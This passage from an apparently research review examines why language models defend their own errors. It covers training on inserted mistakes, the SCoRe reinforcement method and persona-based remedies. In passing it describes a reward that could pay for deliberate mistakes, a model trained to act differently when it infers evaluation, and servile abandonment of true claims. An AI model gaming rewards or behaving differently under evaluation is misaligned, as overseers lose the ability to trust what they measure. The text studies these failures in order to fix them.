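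The two DeepSeek models learned to correct themselves by imitating text, so closing the blind spot for inserted errors does not require training on a model's own output. People seldom write such traces, though. Tsui argues that they appear because reinforcement learning on final answers lets a model explore paths that contain errors and still rewards it for reaching the right answer. If so, the first model learned to correct itself by practicing on its own attempts, and the others learned by imitating the resulting traces. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) treats the blind spot as an established finding and looks for a mathematical origin.

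### Putting mistakes into pretraining text

Ye, Xu and colleagues agree with the author account that ordinary text lacks corrections because people who notice a mistake in an article delete it. They tested the effect of keeping both mistakes and their corrections in the pretraining text. At each step of a synthetic solution, their program inserted a wrong step with some probability, followed by its correction. They compared models trained on the same number of tokens with and without these mistakes.

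The models trained on mistakes solved more problems. Within a reasonable range, more mistakes gave better results, even when about half of the steps contained a mistake. The researchers didn't need to exclude the wrong steps from the training objective, and the models seldom wrote wrong steps of their own.

That last result looks odd on the author account, because an ideal predictor of such text would make a mistake at about half of the steps. The way the program chose tokens may explain it. There were many possible wrong steps, so each was unlikely, and a program that always takes the most probable continuation would still pick the correct step. Krestnikov's models likewise favored correct solutions when the errors in the training text were random.

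Adding the mistakes after pretraining was much less effective. When the researchers pretrained a model on error-free solutions and then used LoRA to fine-tune it on solutions with corrections, accuracy did not improve significantly. Training all the parameters helped when there was enough of this data, but the researchers note that this resembles continued pretraining. They conclude that a model pretrained on error-free data can easily learn to detect errors but has difficulty learning to correct them.

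This seems to contradict Tsui, who got a large effect from LoRA fine-tuning on 5,306 examples. The most likely reason is that Llama's pretraining text contained some corrections, though not many, while the synthetic text contained none. Fine-tuning would then have made an existing behavior more common in Llama, and the response to "Wait" suggests that the behavior was already there. The measures also differed, since Ye, Xu and colleagues counted correct solutions to new problems, while Tsui counted recoveries from an error already in the text.

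Ye, Xu and colleagues also found a simple substitute for realistic mistakes. They took a later step from the same solution, inserted it too early, and followed it with the step that belonged there. This worked nearly as well as carefully designed errors. The models evidently did not need to train on their own mistakes, although they did tend to take steps too early.

### Training on the model's own attempts

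*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence for the exposure-bias account's remedy. The study used two Google models, Gemini 1.5 Flash for mathematics and Gemini 1.0 Pro for programming. The model answers a question, receives an instruction to correct any errors there might be, and answers again without being told whether its first answer was wrong.

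"Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning" first tests supervised learning on the original model's attempts. One method, STaR, keeps only the exchanges in which the model turned a wrong answer into a right one. The other, Pair-SFT, matches wrong answers with right answers to the same problem. The paper also tests adding examples in which a right answer stays right. The table compares these methods with SCoRe, the paper's reinforcement learning method, on 500 mathematics problems.

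| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR, with added examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT, with added examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

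When asked to check its answer without training, the model changed right answers to wrong ones more than three times as often as it corrected wrong ones, so the worry about "Wait" matters in practice. Supervised learning mostly taught the model to keep its original answers.

Kumar and colleagues found two causes. One is the mismatch that the exposure-bias account describes. As Pair-SFT training went on, the model became better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts from the original model but worse at correcting its own new first attempts. The programming results follow the same pattern. After Pair-SFT, the model repaired 59.8% of a fixed set of faulty programs by an older Google model, up from 47.3% and close to SCoRe's 60.6%. When it revised its own programs, its success rate fell from 56.1% to 54.3%, while SCoRe's rose from 52.4% to 64.6%. The test has only 164 problems, so the fall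 is three programs, while SCoRe's gain is twenty.

Kumar and colleagues call the other cause behaviour collapse, and training on the model's own attempts does not fix it. Ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts improved both but did not widen the gap between them, because the model soon stopped changing its answer. On the training problems, getting the first attempt right and repeating it earns the same high reward as correcting a poor first attempt. A large model can learn to do the former, which does not help it with new problems. The model then stays consistent with its earlier answer because repetition earned the reward, which is not the usual cause of consistency in any of the three accounts.

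SCoRe avoids the collapse in two stages. In the first, training rewards the second attempt while a penalty keeps the first close to what the original model would have written, so the model cannot succeed by improving only its first attempt. In the second stage, training rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress. With r₁ and r₂ equal to 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the total is

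r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

where α is a positive constant, ideally above 1. If α is 2, a corrected answer earns 3, two right answers earn 2, two wrong answers earn 0 and a spoiled answer earns −1. As written, the sum pays more for a mistake followed by a correction than for being right twice, which could reward deliberate mistakes. That does not seem to have happened, since first attempts improved from 52.6% to 60.0%.

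The second attempt scored 4.4 points higher than the first with the full method, 2.2 points higher without the first stage and 2.6 points higher without the bonus. When the researchers rewarded only a single attempt, the second attempt scored 2.4 points lower than the first.

The mathematics result is weaker evidence that training can stop a model from defending its errors. The change in accuracy between attempts improved by 15.6 points compared with the untrained model, from a loss of 11.2 to a gain of 4.4. Of those 15.6 points, 14.4 came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 came from correcting more wrong answers. The model still corrected only 14.5% of its wrong answers, up from about 10%. In programming, 7.3 of the 9.2 points came from additional corrections. The model may often get a hard mathematics problem wrong because it can't solve it on either attempt,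 and reducing consistency pressure wouldn't help with that.

### Changing what an error implies

Marks and colleagues' version of the persona account suggests a remedy that leaves the undesirable text unchanged. Inoculation prompting, from two 2025 studies, changes the user's request in the training examples so that the undesirable reply becomes acceptable. For example, training prompts that explicitly asked for insecure code kept the model from becoming broadly malicious. Marks and colleagues explain that the prompt changes what the reply implies about the Assistant.

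In the earlier example of three kinds of programmer, seeing insecure code that nobody had requested raised the malicious share from 1% to 5.6%. Now suppose that when someone asks for such code, the malicious and careless programmers write it 95% of the time and the careful ones 80%. Seeing the code then raises the malicious share only to about 1.1%, because most programmers of all three kinds would write it on request.

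A prompt could do the same for a false claim in a conversation. In the example of careful and mistaken speakers, suppose the developer writes in the prompt that the Assistant's first guesses on such questions are often wrong and that it checks them afterwards. If a model then predicted as if careful speakers get 20% of first guesses wrong but only 1% of later claims, a false first guess would raise the probability of a mistaken speaker to only about 19%, and the next claim would be false 18% of the time instead of 74.5%.

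Exposure bias predicts no benefit from a prompt that excuses the false claim, because the false words remain and the model has had no more practice with them. The author account predicts the same benefit as the persona account, because both use the same calculation about who is speaking. The prompt can help only if the model treats the false claim as evidence about the speaker. If GPT-4 offered false factors for 9677 only because people usually justify a "No", excusing the "No" would change little.

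Training a model on descriptions of the character is a better way to tell the author and persona accounts apart. Marks and colleagues cite a study by Lukas Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on many paraphrases of a sentence stating that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The training text had no examples of Pangolin speaking German, but when the researchers told the model to respond as Pangolin, it replied in German. In a study by Hua and colleagues, the training documents described Llama Nemotron, the model under study, as adding type hints (notes on what kind of data a program handles) to its Python code only during evaluations. The model then added them when it was told, or could infer, that someone was evaluating it.

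Developers could write similar documents about an Assistant that withdraws its false claims, without including any false claims or retractions in them. The documents would then give the model no practice with errors and no examples of authors taking claims back, so if it retracted more claims afterwards, that would support the persona account specifically. The test should also include true claims that a user disputes, because an honest character would keep those, while a servile one would give them up along with the false ones.

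Even an honest character can correct only the mistakes it notices, and on the persona account, the speaker in GPT-4's reply about 9677 did not notice its mistake. Training the Assistant to admit mistakes might therefore make it apologize when a user objects without making it more likely to correct itself unprompted. A habit of checking, which correction traces teach directly, may matter more than willingness to admit fault.

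### Telling practice from imitation

A remedy can work even if the theory behind it is wrong. Reinforcement learning on right answers would make a model abandon false claims whether its defense of them came from imitating authors, from lack of practice or from playing a stubborn character, because the reward changes the target in all three cases. The success of SCoRe is therefore weak evidence about why Gemini had trouble correcting itself. Pair-SFT helped with another model's programs but not with the model's own, and this result is more informative because the two kinds of error had the same remedy and differed mainly in which model had made them.

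Correction traces have the opposite problem, since each one contains both an error to practise on and an author who retracts it. Researchers could separate the effects of the two by fine-tuning copies of one model on three sets of equal length. The first would contain the model's own errors followed by retractions, the second would contain other writers' errors followed by retractions, and the third would contain the model's own errors followed by what people write when they believe such claims. If lack of practice is the problem, the third set should help somewhat, because it makes the model's own errors familiar. On the author account, a model trained on the third set should defend its errors at least as firmly as before.

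The test would have to include the model's own errors as well as inserted ones. Tsui's fine-tuning results concern inserted errors, and Kumar and colleagues found that a model can correct a fixed set of errors and still fail to correct its own. The test would also have to count how many right answers each version abandons, since a model that retracts everything would score perfectly on a test made only of mistakes.
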